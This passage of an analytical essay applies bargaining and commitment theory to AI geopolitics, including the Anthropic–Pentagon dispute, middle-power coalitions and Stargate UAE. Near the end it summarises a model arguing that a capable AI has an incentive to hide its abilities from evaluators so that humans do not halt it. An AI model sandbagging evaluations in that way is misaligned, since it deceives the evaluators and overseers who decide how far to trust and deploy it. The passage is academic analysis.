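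Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, because treasuries would have to risk hundreds of billions on a speculative venture. He told Reed (2026) that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. He also rejects cheaper versions, arguing that a model some months behind the frontier is little help if Washington withholds the best ones. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that this all-or-nothing standard may become an argument for doing nothing.

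The example partly supports that reply, since a shared model worth only 25 to each state still improves their terms. Leicht concedes that models behind the frontier slightly reduce American developers' leverage. But they reduce it only while the lab is willing and able to sell, and his proposal is meant for a world in which it isn't.

### Joining one side, or neither

Aligning with a great power can be worth more to a state than joining a coalition if the great power offers a larger deal. Suppose an exclusive partnership raises the value of the state's deal from 100 to 130 but leaves the state with no fallback. Nash's formula gives it 65 − 20 = 45, more than the 42.5 it would get in the coalition. Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up the aim of full technological independence and used its capital and energy to negotiate access to advanced American models and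 a place in the Stargate data-centre project. Leicht too would rather have the United States build the models, while its allies supply things it would be reluctant to lose, than pursue the $500 billion project.

The 45 lasts only as long as the partner keeps its word, and a state without a fallback can do little if the partner breaks it. ECFR's *Capability club* notes that even Britain's special relationship with the United States began to erode when Washington used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions. Leicht thinks the administration did not seriously consider the effects on allies when it issued the June 2026 directive.

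A state that commits to neither great power can keep both competing for its support. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states" that delay their choices, align with a great power only on some matters, and broker between competing systems of rules. China is now competing more visibly for partners. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that in July President Xi promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

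Chatham House warns that a state pursuing ambiguity by buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers may attract suspicion from all three, and needs the expertise to make their systems work together. It thinks this approach suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the resources for it and face no immediate threat to their existence.

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the choice depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap ones. Controlling a supply-chain bottleneck is valuable in almost all of their scenarios, and most valuable in the scenarios most dangerous for middle powers.

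In practice, many governments have not had to choose. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. When 35 countries signed its declaration in June, the US official in charge said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). In September, 22 leaders and ministers called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. Australia, Singapore and the UAE backed that call, then signed another Pax Silica declaration on supply chains in November (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)).

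### What states have agreed so far

Cooperation has gone furthest on testing methods. Ten members, including Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, share knowledge through an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Because the United States is a member, the network is hardly a bargaining bloc for weaker states. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026 and agreed to explore coordinated evaluations (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026)). In November, Britain and Norway "committed to explore" cooperation on computing power and testing (the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

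Canada wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that no such body existed when Canada's AI minister discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September.

The EU's AI Act binds all its member states, which makes the EU the clearest case of pooled regulatory authority. The September call has since gained more than 30 endorsements, but it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and requires no tests, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Britain's technology secretary said in April that work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work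 with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain now wants the G20 to agree on an AI compact by November 2027. The compact would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form it would take, according to a Politico analysis summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

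EU countries pool some computing power through a joint supercomputing programme. But neither the September call nor Britain's statements with Canada and Norway commit anyone to buy frontier models jointly or to refuse separate deals. Singapore's prime minister signed the call, and in October Singapore signed its own memorandum with Anthropic.

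## Binding oneself to win a better deal

A coalition gets better terms by giving its members a better fallback. A party can also get better terms without improving its fallback, by making itself unable to accept worse terms. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that two bargainers usually have a range of deals that both prefer to no deal. At any point in that range, at least one of them would concede more to save the agreement, so each concedes only when it believes the other won't. A party that visibly cannot concede can therefore force the other to do so.

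In the running example, Nash's formula gives the lab 65 and the state 35. Suppose the state's parliament passes a law that forbids ministers to sign for less than 55, then adjourns until next year. The lab can now get 45 with a deal or 40 without one, so it accepts the deal. The state gains 20, although its fallback is still worth only 10.

The lab also bound itself when it set aside 31 as a penalty for breaking its promise, but it did so to make the state trust it, and both sides gained. The state's new law, by contrast, only moves value from the lab to the state.

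Schelling got the idea as a graduate student from reviews of the book that founded game theory. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he then spent five years seeing it at work in foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote it up.

### What makes a bind effective

Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

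The seller must know about the bet, since a secret one would restrict the buyer without influencing the seller. The bet must also be hard to undo. Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. The buyer must also commit first. If the seller has already bound himself to $19,000, or if each mails a binding final offer before receiving the other's, there is no sale.

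A party can also bind itself to a demand that is too high. If the parliament had insisted on 65, the lab would have received 35, less than its fallback of 40, and would have walked away.

Few negotiators place bets, but several ordinary arrangements do the same job:

- **Delegated negotiators.** An agent can carry instructions that nobody can change in time. American officials who negotiate under a statute have a firm position if Congress will not meet again before the talks end. A constitution that only a referendum can amend is firmer still.
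- **Public red lines.** Leaders announce a demand so that voters would punish a retreat. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members to expect $2 an hour when management will probably offer $1.60, until the officials would lose their posts by settling for less.
- **Other negotiations.** A party with many customers can argue that a concession to one would become a concession to all. A published policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, can support the same argument.

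A commitment to a principle is more credible than a commitment to a number. Nobody would believe that a union will strike for exactly $2.07½, but a threat to strike for a cost-of-living formula that produces that figure might be credible.

The other side can try to weaken a commitment. It can insist on secrecy, which removes the audience that would punish a retreat. It can add subjects to the talks until nobody can compare the result with the original demand. It can also offer an interpretation of the commitment under which a concession no longer looks like one. Schelling thought a party wanting a concession should help its opponent find such an excuse.

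### When both sides try it

In a simple example, two sides in equal positions can divide 100 if they agree, and each gets 10 if they don't, so Nash's formula gives each 50. Before the talks, each side can either stay flexible or commit to demanding 70. A commitment holds with probability *q*. Otherwise it fails, and the side that made it can back down without penalty, as when a minister's pledge turns out to matter less to voters than everyone expected.

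If only one side commits, it gets 70 when the commitment holds and 50 when it fails:

committed side: 70*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 + 20*q*

flexible side: 30*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 20*q*

If both commit, both commitments hold with probability *q*², and each side gets 10. With probability *q*(1 − *q*) a side's own commitment holds and the other's fails, and it gets 70. The reverse, which gives it 30, is equally likely. Both fail with probability (1 − *q*)², and each gets 50. Each side therefore expects

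10*q*² + 100*q*(1 − *q*) + 50(1 − *q*)² = 50 − 40*q*²

At *q* = 0.4, one side's expected payoffs are:

| | The other side stays flexible | The other side commits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This side stays flexible | 50 | 42 |
| This side commits | 58 | 43.6 |

Each side does better by committing, whatever the other does, so both commit. Each then expects 43.6, compared with 50 if both had stayed flexible, and they reach an impasse 16% of the time.

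The same happens at any *q* below 0.5. Committing is always worthwhile against a flexible opponent. If the opponent also commits, a side's choice matters only if its own commitment would hold. In that case, committing gains it 20 if the opponent's commitment fails (70 instead of 50) and loses it 20 if the opponent's holds (10 instead of 30). When *q* is below 0.5, the gain is more likely than the loss, so committing is still worthwhile.

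When *q* is above 0.5, a side that expects the other to commit does better to give way. At *q* = 0.8, it expects 34 from giving way and 24.4 from committing too, while a side that commits alone expects 66. There are therefore two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way, and each side prefers the one in which it commits. In a third equilibrium, neither side knows what the other will do, and each commits with probability 1/(2*q*). The chance of an impasse is then 25% and each side expects 40, for any *q* above 0.5. Commitments that will probably fail can still be harmful, because both sides have reason to make them.

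In 1982 Vincent Crawford first put Schelling's idea into a formal model in which bargainers make their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Each later learns its own loss but not the other's. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) simplifies the model so that each bargainer either loses nothing by backing down or, with probability *q*, loses too much to do it. An equilibrium with a *q*² chance of impasse always exists, and when *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

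In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, bargainers also choose how much to demand, and both of them demand the whole surplus. The worked example shows why greed spreads. If each side can commit to a demand of *d*, committing against a committed opponent gains *d* − 50 when the opponent's commitment fails and loses 90 − *d* when it holds. It is therefore worthwhile when *q* is below (*d* − 50)/40:

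| Each side's demand | Both sides commit when *q* is below |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 1 |

A side facing a demand for 90 would get 10 whether it gave way or reached an impasse, so it loses nothing by holding out. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds this into a model in which a side loses more by backing down the further it has to retreat. In this model, a modest demand weakens the opponent's commitment because the opponent has less far to retreat and so loses less by backing down.

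In some models of commitment, both sides know how much each would lose by backing down, so they can foresee who would yield and settle at once. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, found that a side's share then rises with its marginal cost of revoking its demand. Dutta's 2011 paper describes a case from that year in which the potential losses became clear only after both sides had made their demands. The campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, and neither could predict public opinion. Hazare's support turned out to be enormous, so he had far more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down.

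In a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000), there is a small chance that a bargainer is genuinely obstinate, and rational bargainers imitate the obstinate ones to get a larger share. Talks can then drag on while each side waits for the other to stop pretending. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that outside options may cancel this effect, presumably because a party that can buy elsewhere has less reason to wait to find out whether the other side is really obstinate.

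The laboratory evidence is more favorable to commitment than most of these models. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena bargained in pairs over 12 euros. One student proposed a split, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, responders could first bind themselves irrevocably to refuse anything below a sum of their choice. A selfish and rational responder would demand 10 euros, but none did. They demanded about 6.4 on average and earned about as much as the proposers. When both students could commit, almost all of them eventually claimed 5 or 6, and impasses nearly disappeared. Pairs without any commitments reached agreement less often.

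These commitments could not fail, and an equal split of 12 euros is an obvious agreement to reach. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a demand and how much they would lose by backing down. Proposers conceded more when the commitments were credible. But responders behaved the same way whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to, which is how two sides end up committed to incompatible demands.

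### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. In July it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

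Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and worried about what AI surveillance would do to civil liberties. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the Pentagon held that once it acquires a technology it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how the military operates. Both positions are reasonable. Officials who answer to Congress and the courts have a better claim than a company to decide what the armed forces may do. But a company may decline to sell a product for a task it thinks the product can't perform safely, and the Pentagon could buy from somebody else.

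In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Formal notices under two statutes followed on 4 March.

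Within a day of the February orders, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks and accepted their use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without the human control that law or policy requires. This resembles the face-saving formula that Schelling described, since each side could say it had kept its principle. But limits that follow existing law and policy no longer hold when the law or policy changes.

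### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two notices in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August, when she called them "illegal and baseless". The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models after delivery, and that a company increasingly hostile in the press could not be trusted. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found the government's conduct inconsistent. Days before he labelled Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had wanted to compel it to supply its technology. Officials were also still discussing work with its Mythos model.

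On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon believed the contract authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

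The evidence behind that fear was fairly thin. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and past refusals of government tasks that it had since resolved. A buyer planning a military operation could still reasonably worry about another refusal. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover the risk posed by a contractor that enforces its limits openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

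The rulings differ partly because the statutes do, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out:

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give Anthropic notice first | Violated its right to due process | Harmless error |
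| Result | Designation blocked | Designation stands |

In practice the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and order contractors to stop using it in Pentagon work. It had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. Other federal agencies may still buy from the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*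 (2026), judged a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How well the model explains the dispute

The breakdown looks much like a clash of commitments. Anthropic gave up all but two of its limits and took a public stand on those two, both of which rest on principles. The Pentagon's demand also rested on a principle, and conceding to Anthropic would have invited the Pentagon's other suppliers to ask for the same.

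Those suppliers also reduced what the Pentagon would lose by holding firm. Suppose an impasse is worth 25 to it instead of 10, with the other numbers in the symmetric example unchanged. If the Pentagon holds out against a lab that also holds out, it then ends up only 5 worse off than if it had not, so committing is worthwhile unless the lab is more than 80% likely to hold out.

The calculation gives the opposite result for Anthropic. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports the lab's warning that the designation could cost it billions in lost business and damage to its reputation. If an impasse leaves Anthropic with −20, it loses 50 by holding out against a firm opponent. It should then give way once the Pentagon's chance of holding firm is above about 29%, but it held out.

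Timing may be part of the reason. Schelling observed that a threat cannot deter someone who is already committed, and can only make the damage to both sides certain. Anthropic had set its limits before the Pentagon made its demand. Anthropic may also have doubted that the Pentagon would carry out its threat, since a department that considers compelling a company to supply its product evidently wants the product.

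I would put more weight on a simpler explanation, which is that the limits were not a tactic.

If Anthropic considers supplying those two uses worse than losing the Pentagon's business, then there was never a deal allowing them that both sides preferred to no deal. The model assumes a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, so it would not apply. OpenAI's agreement suggests that some wording could have satisfied the Pentagon, but not that the same wording would have satisfied Anthropic. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

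The bargaining model also stops at the impasse, whereas the Pentagon went on to punish Anthropic. Carrying out a threat that has already failed usually hurts both sides, and the Pentagon lost an AI model it had wanted. Schelling explains that a party may do it anyway for the sake of its reputation, so that others believe its next threat. Judge Lin found a very similar motive in the record, a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", and it helped to make the punishment unlawful in her court.

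The impasse has been only partial. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers who commit to incompatible demands and then wait each other out until one commitment wears off. The government-wide ban wore off within months, partly because Lin blocked it and partly because agencies wanted Mythos. The two sides have not changed their positions on military use and are now fighting over them in court.

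The D.C. Circuit's ruling could change how other labs bargain. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude, where they are harder to undo than a clause in a contract. In Schelling's terms that makes them a stronger commitment, but the court's majority counted them as evidence of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has told the court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the decision stands, a lab that wants military contracts has reason to keep its limits in a form it can easily give up, which gives the Pentagon less reason to believe the lab will keep them.

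## Promises that fail when power is shifting

In the running example, a deposit of 31 was enough to make the lab keep its promise because breaking it would gain the lab only 30. If the lab's models keep improving, the gain from breaking its promise keeps growing, and the state has to expect that a much stronger lab will reopen this year's deal.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this problem to explain why states sometimes go to war when both would rather avoid it. War is destructive, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer. But a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state may therefore attack while its odds are still good, even if it expects no attack from its rival, only much worse terms in peacetime. This can happen even when neither state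 is greedy or badly informed.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Two sides divide a pie worth 1 in each of two periods. The rising side makes the offers, and δ is the discount factor. If the declining side acts now, it secures a share *p*1 minus *c* in each period. If it waits, it can still act in the second period, but it will secure only *p*2 minus *c*.

In the second period the rising side offers the least that the declining side will accept. That is *p*2 − *c*, which is what the declining side would get by acting then. In the first period the rising side can be as generous as it likes, but it cannot hand over more than the whole pie. Waiting is therefore worth at most

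1 + δ(*p*2 − *c*)

and acting now is worth

(*p*1 − *c*) + δ(*p*1 − *c*)

No peaceful deal is possible when acting is worth more, which simplifies to

*p*1 − *c* + δ(*p*1 − *p*2) > 1

With *p*1 = 0.8, *c* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the outcome depends on how far the declining side's position will fall:

| *p*2 | Acting now is worth | Waiting is worth at most | Left side of the condition | Peaceful deal |
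| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 1.24 | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 1.45 | 0.88 | Possible |

The tipping point is a *p*2 of about 0.47.

Acting early is wasteful. When *p*2 is 0.2, a split of 0.75 for the declining side and 0.25 for the rising side in both periods would give them about 1.43 and 0.48 respectively. If the declining side acts early, they get 1.33 and 0.38. Both would prefer the split, but in the second period the rising side would cut the declining side's share from 0.75 to 0.1, and the declining side would have to accept.

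The result doesn't depend much on who makes the offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) lets the declining side make the offers, so it also captures whatever the rising side would lose in a conflict. If that loss is also 0.1, the declining side gets 0.3 in the second period instead of 0.1. Waiting is then worth 1.27, which is still less than 1.33.

The length of the future matters more, because one generous period cannot make up for many poor ones. With a third period in which the declining side's position stays at 0.6, the deal that was possible in the table fails too, since acting is worth 1.90 to that side and waiting at most 1.86.

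Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the surplus from avoiding a conflict. He shows that the same rule covers attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over sources of power, such as strategic territory.

German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war. But he doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

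### Restraining a lab while it is still possible

A government might see itself as the declining side and a frontier lab as the rising one. Acting now could mean imposing strict licensing, capping computing power or taking over the lab. The cost *c* would include slower growth and ground lost to foreign rivals. *p*2 is the influence the government would still have once its armed forces and ministries could not manage without the lab's models.

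An AI lab can offer a government a lot today, such as early access, discounts and a say in release decisions. It can also promise to keep accepting oversight, and its managers may mean it. But the government still has to consider what later managers would do if they could refuse oversight with few consequences.

A government can have reason to act now even when it is uncertain about *p*2. If it thinks *p*2 is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the expected value is 0.4, which is below the tipping point, so it should restrain the lab. Half the time, *p*2 will turn out to be 0.6, and the government will have restrained a lab it could have made a deal with.

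But Fearon's states have no authority above them, whereas a lab operates under its home government's laws. A single order in June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline. A lab's growth weakens the government only if officials become unwilling to use those laws, and the evidence on that is mixed. Agencies sought access to Mythos during the government's boycott of Anthropic, but the Pentagon still carried out its threat against a supplier whose model it wanted.

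The model also fixes the size of the pie at 1, but restraining a lab might prevent growth that would benefit the government too. If waiting let the second-period pie grow to more than about 2.3 while acting kept it at 1, the government would do better to wait even if *p*2 were 0.2. I suspect the prospect of growth, more than trust in the labs' promises, is why governments that take the danger seriously still hesitate.

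Governments also tend to be impatient. A discount factor of 0.5 lowers the left side of the condition from 1.24 to exactly 1, so a government that cares any less about the next period will not act.

The least realistic assumption is that acting locks in a share. Restraining one lab leaves its rivals at home and abroad free to continue, and the next administration can lift the restraint. If the gain lasts only one period, acting is worth about 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.79, compared with 1.09 for waiting.

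*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) models this problem with humans on one side and AI systems on the other. After the first period, humans can either halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, which preserves the first period's terms, or continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt when they expect worse terms later, even if both sides could have gained by continuing. This loss would disappear if the AI could bind itself to a later share.

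Mohseni's argument depends on an AI that may eventually need nothing from humans, so it doesn't apply directly to a government and a lab. A lab consists of people who need customers, electricity and legal protection. One of his results probably still applies. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to hide its abilities unless hiding them has serious drawbacks or evaluators are likely to catch it. A government that restrains labs once their models pass a capability threshold gives the labs a similar reason to keep their models' scores below it.

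### The obsolescing bargain

Sometimes the investor's position weakens after it invests. Raymond Vernon called this the *obsolescing bargain* in 1971, and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) traces how the idea developed. A multinational company that could invest in several countries gets good terms from the one it chooses. Once it has built a mine there, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize the site. Local firms may also learn to do the company's work.

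This is the two-step promise from the running example, with a government in place of the lab. Suppose a company spends 60 on a mine that will yield 100, and the government promises to take only 20. Once the company has built the mine, it could recover perhaps 10 by closing down, so the government can raise its take to nearly 90. If the company foresees this, it won't build the mine.

Governments nationalised many foreign-owned mines and oil fields in the early 1970s, but companies could sometimes protect themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had already built alliances inside and outside the country and recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, recovered nothing.

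The pattern is much weaker in manufacturing, particularly in high technology. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study found that manufacturing bargains mostly did not obsolesce. A host that depends on a company for new products and technology loses them if it seizes the factory. In Mexico, foreign carmakers even gained bargaining power after they arrived, as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them.

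A data centre combines features of both cases. Its buildings and power lines are as immovable as a mine, but its value depends on a continuing supply of chips, software and models. Suppose the site yields 100 with that supply but would be worth only 15 to a government that seized it and lost the supply. A government promised 20 would then gain more by keeping the agreement than by seizing the site.

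### Who holds the leverage in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, will build it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the launch statement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set a target of 200 megawatts in operation in 2026, and the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

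By Vernon's reasoning, the UAE would gain leverage as the buildings went up. But G42 is building them, which means much of the sunk investment is presumably Emirati. The chips and much of the software come from American companies, so it is the US government that can rewrite the terms.

The United States has already reserved the right to reconsider the chip access it gave two Emirati companies. The Commerce Department's July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the UAE government, G42 and G42's cloud division Core42 import advanced chips without a licence. If the two companies have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to keep this exemption. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a requirement and did not know how the companies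 could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake.

The rule also gives licence-free status to eight American companies building in the UAE, and the April deadline does not apply to them. Washington could therefore tighten terms for G42 without formally cutting off the American companies, though this might still delay Stargate UAE.

The UAE has its own leverage. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its cooperation matters more to Washington because of the war with Iran. Its investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who sees a "lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies and doubts that Washington would reverse course completely. June Park, a political economist,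 expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its present status without restructuring G42.

Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain relies on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. In November the United States approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centres there, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). The American owners take on some of the risk Vernon described, that a host government will change the terms once the investment is made, and Qatar remains exposed to a change in American policy.

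American companies cannot promise that this policy will stay the same. The same month, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, and the Commerce Department introduced new restrictions to stop companies using overseas sites to get around chip controls (The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026)). Some Gulf businesses welcomed the prospect of less American competition, although tighter controls could delay their projects.

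Competition among the hosts weakens their position. Mohseni proves that when several identical groups can supply what the stronger side needs, each gets only what it would get without a deal, however much the stronger side needs the supply. The Gulf states are not identical, but all offer land, energy and capital, and each is building its own infrastructure. None of them can yet replace Nvidia, whose best chips have no equal for training models, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals.

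### Slower shifts and smaller steps

If a shift in power is slow enough, the rising side can compensate the declining side as the shift happens. Suppose the two sides divide one pie each period, forever, with the same costs and discount factor. If the declining side's position falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in one step, the rising side would have to give it 6.1 pies in the first period to prevent it from acting, but only one is available. If the same fall is spread over 20 periods, at 0.03 a period, a first payment of 0.97 is enough, and the payments shrink after that.

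Slower AI development would have this effect only if it slowed the growth of the labs' power over governments, and a lab that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival.

Small steps help when each concession also makes the other side stronger. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands that the Soviet Union wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and their refusal led to war. In Fearon's model, small concessions that shift the balance of power only slightly need not lead to war, but one that shifts it abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can. Powell calculates how large the shift must be to cause war when both sides are patient. If war would destroy a tenth of everything at stake, the concession has to raise the stronger side's chance of winning by about 11 percentage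 points.

A state adopting a lab's models can apply the same test. Using them to draft letters changes little and is easy to reverse. Putting them in charge of hospital records or the electricity grid could give the lab lasting bargaining power, much as ceding a mountain pass strengthens a rival state, even if that contract costs less. The US government has also moved in steps with the UAE, first approving up to 35,000 chips and later granting licence-free access with an expiry date.

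### Handing over control

The rising side can also give away part of its future strength. In the two-period example with a *p*2 of 0.2, the declining side acts and the rising side ends up with 0.38. If the rising side first hands over enough control to raise *p*2 to 0.5, the left side of the condition falls to 0.97 and a deal becomes possible. The rising side then has to give up 0.97 in the first period but keeps 0.6 in the second, for a discounted total of 0.57, which is more than the 0.38 it would otherwise get.

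Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of *compensation*, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, to reduce their incentive to attack.

The best-known study of control rights, Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), argues that lenders distrusted England's Stuart kings, who could force loans and delay repayment. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and oversaw royal spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Many members of Parliament had reason to want lenders repaid. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders now believed the Crown's promises. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) question how quickly this trust developed, since interest rates on the debt stayed high for about four decades.

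A lab could transfer control by giving its home government a veto over certain uses or a seat on the body that decides on releases. That would bind the lab more firmly than a pledge, because later management could not simply withdraw it. Similarly, Parliament was a useful check partly because the king could not command it. But the government would then hold the power, and everyone who depends on the lab would need a reason to trust the government.

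Washington loses some of its hold over chips once they leave the country, and it used to block large exports to the Gulf for fear that they would reach China. If G42 met the demand to become American-owned, that worry would ease, but Abu Dhabi would lose control of its leading AI company and still have no guarantee of future exports.

Estonia has a more benign version of the arrangement. Since 2019 it has kept copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonia's approval. Gulf officials are interested in such "digital embassies", partly because strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. But a host country may not want to store data it cannot inspect.

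The most useful control right for a small state that buys access to models might be permission to keep running the version it already has, on its own computers, if the supplier withdraws. Mohseni points out that the terms of any commitment device are also bargained over, and depend on the power each side has at the time. A state would therefore get better terms for this right if it negotiated before rebuilding its hospitals around the model.

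## Repeated dealings that make promises enforce themselves

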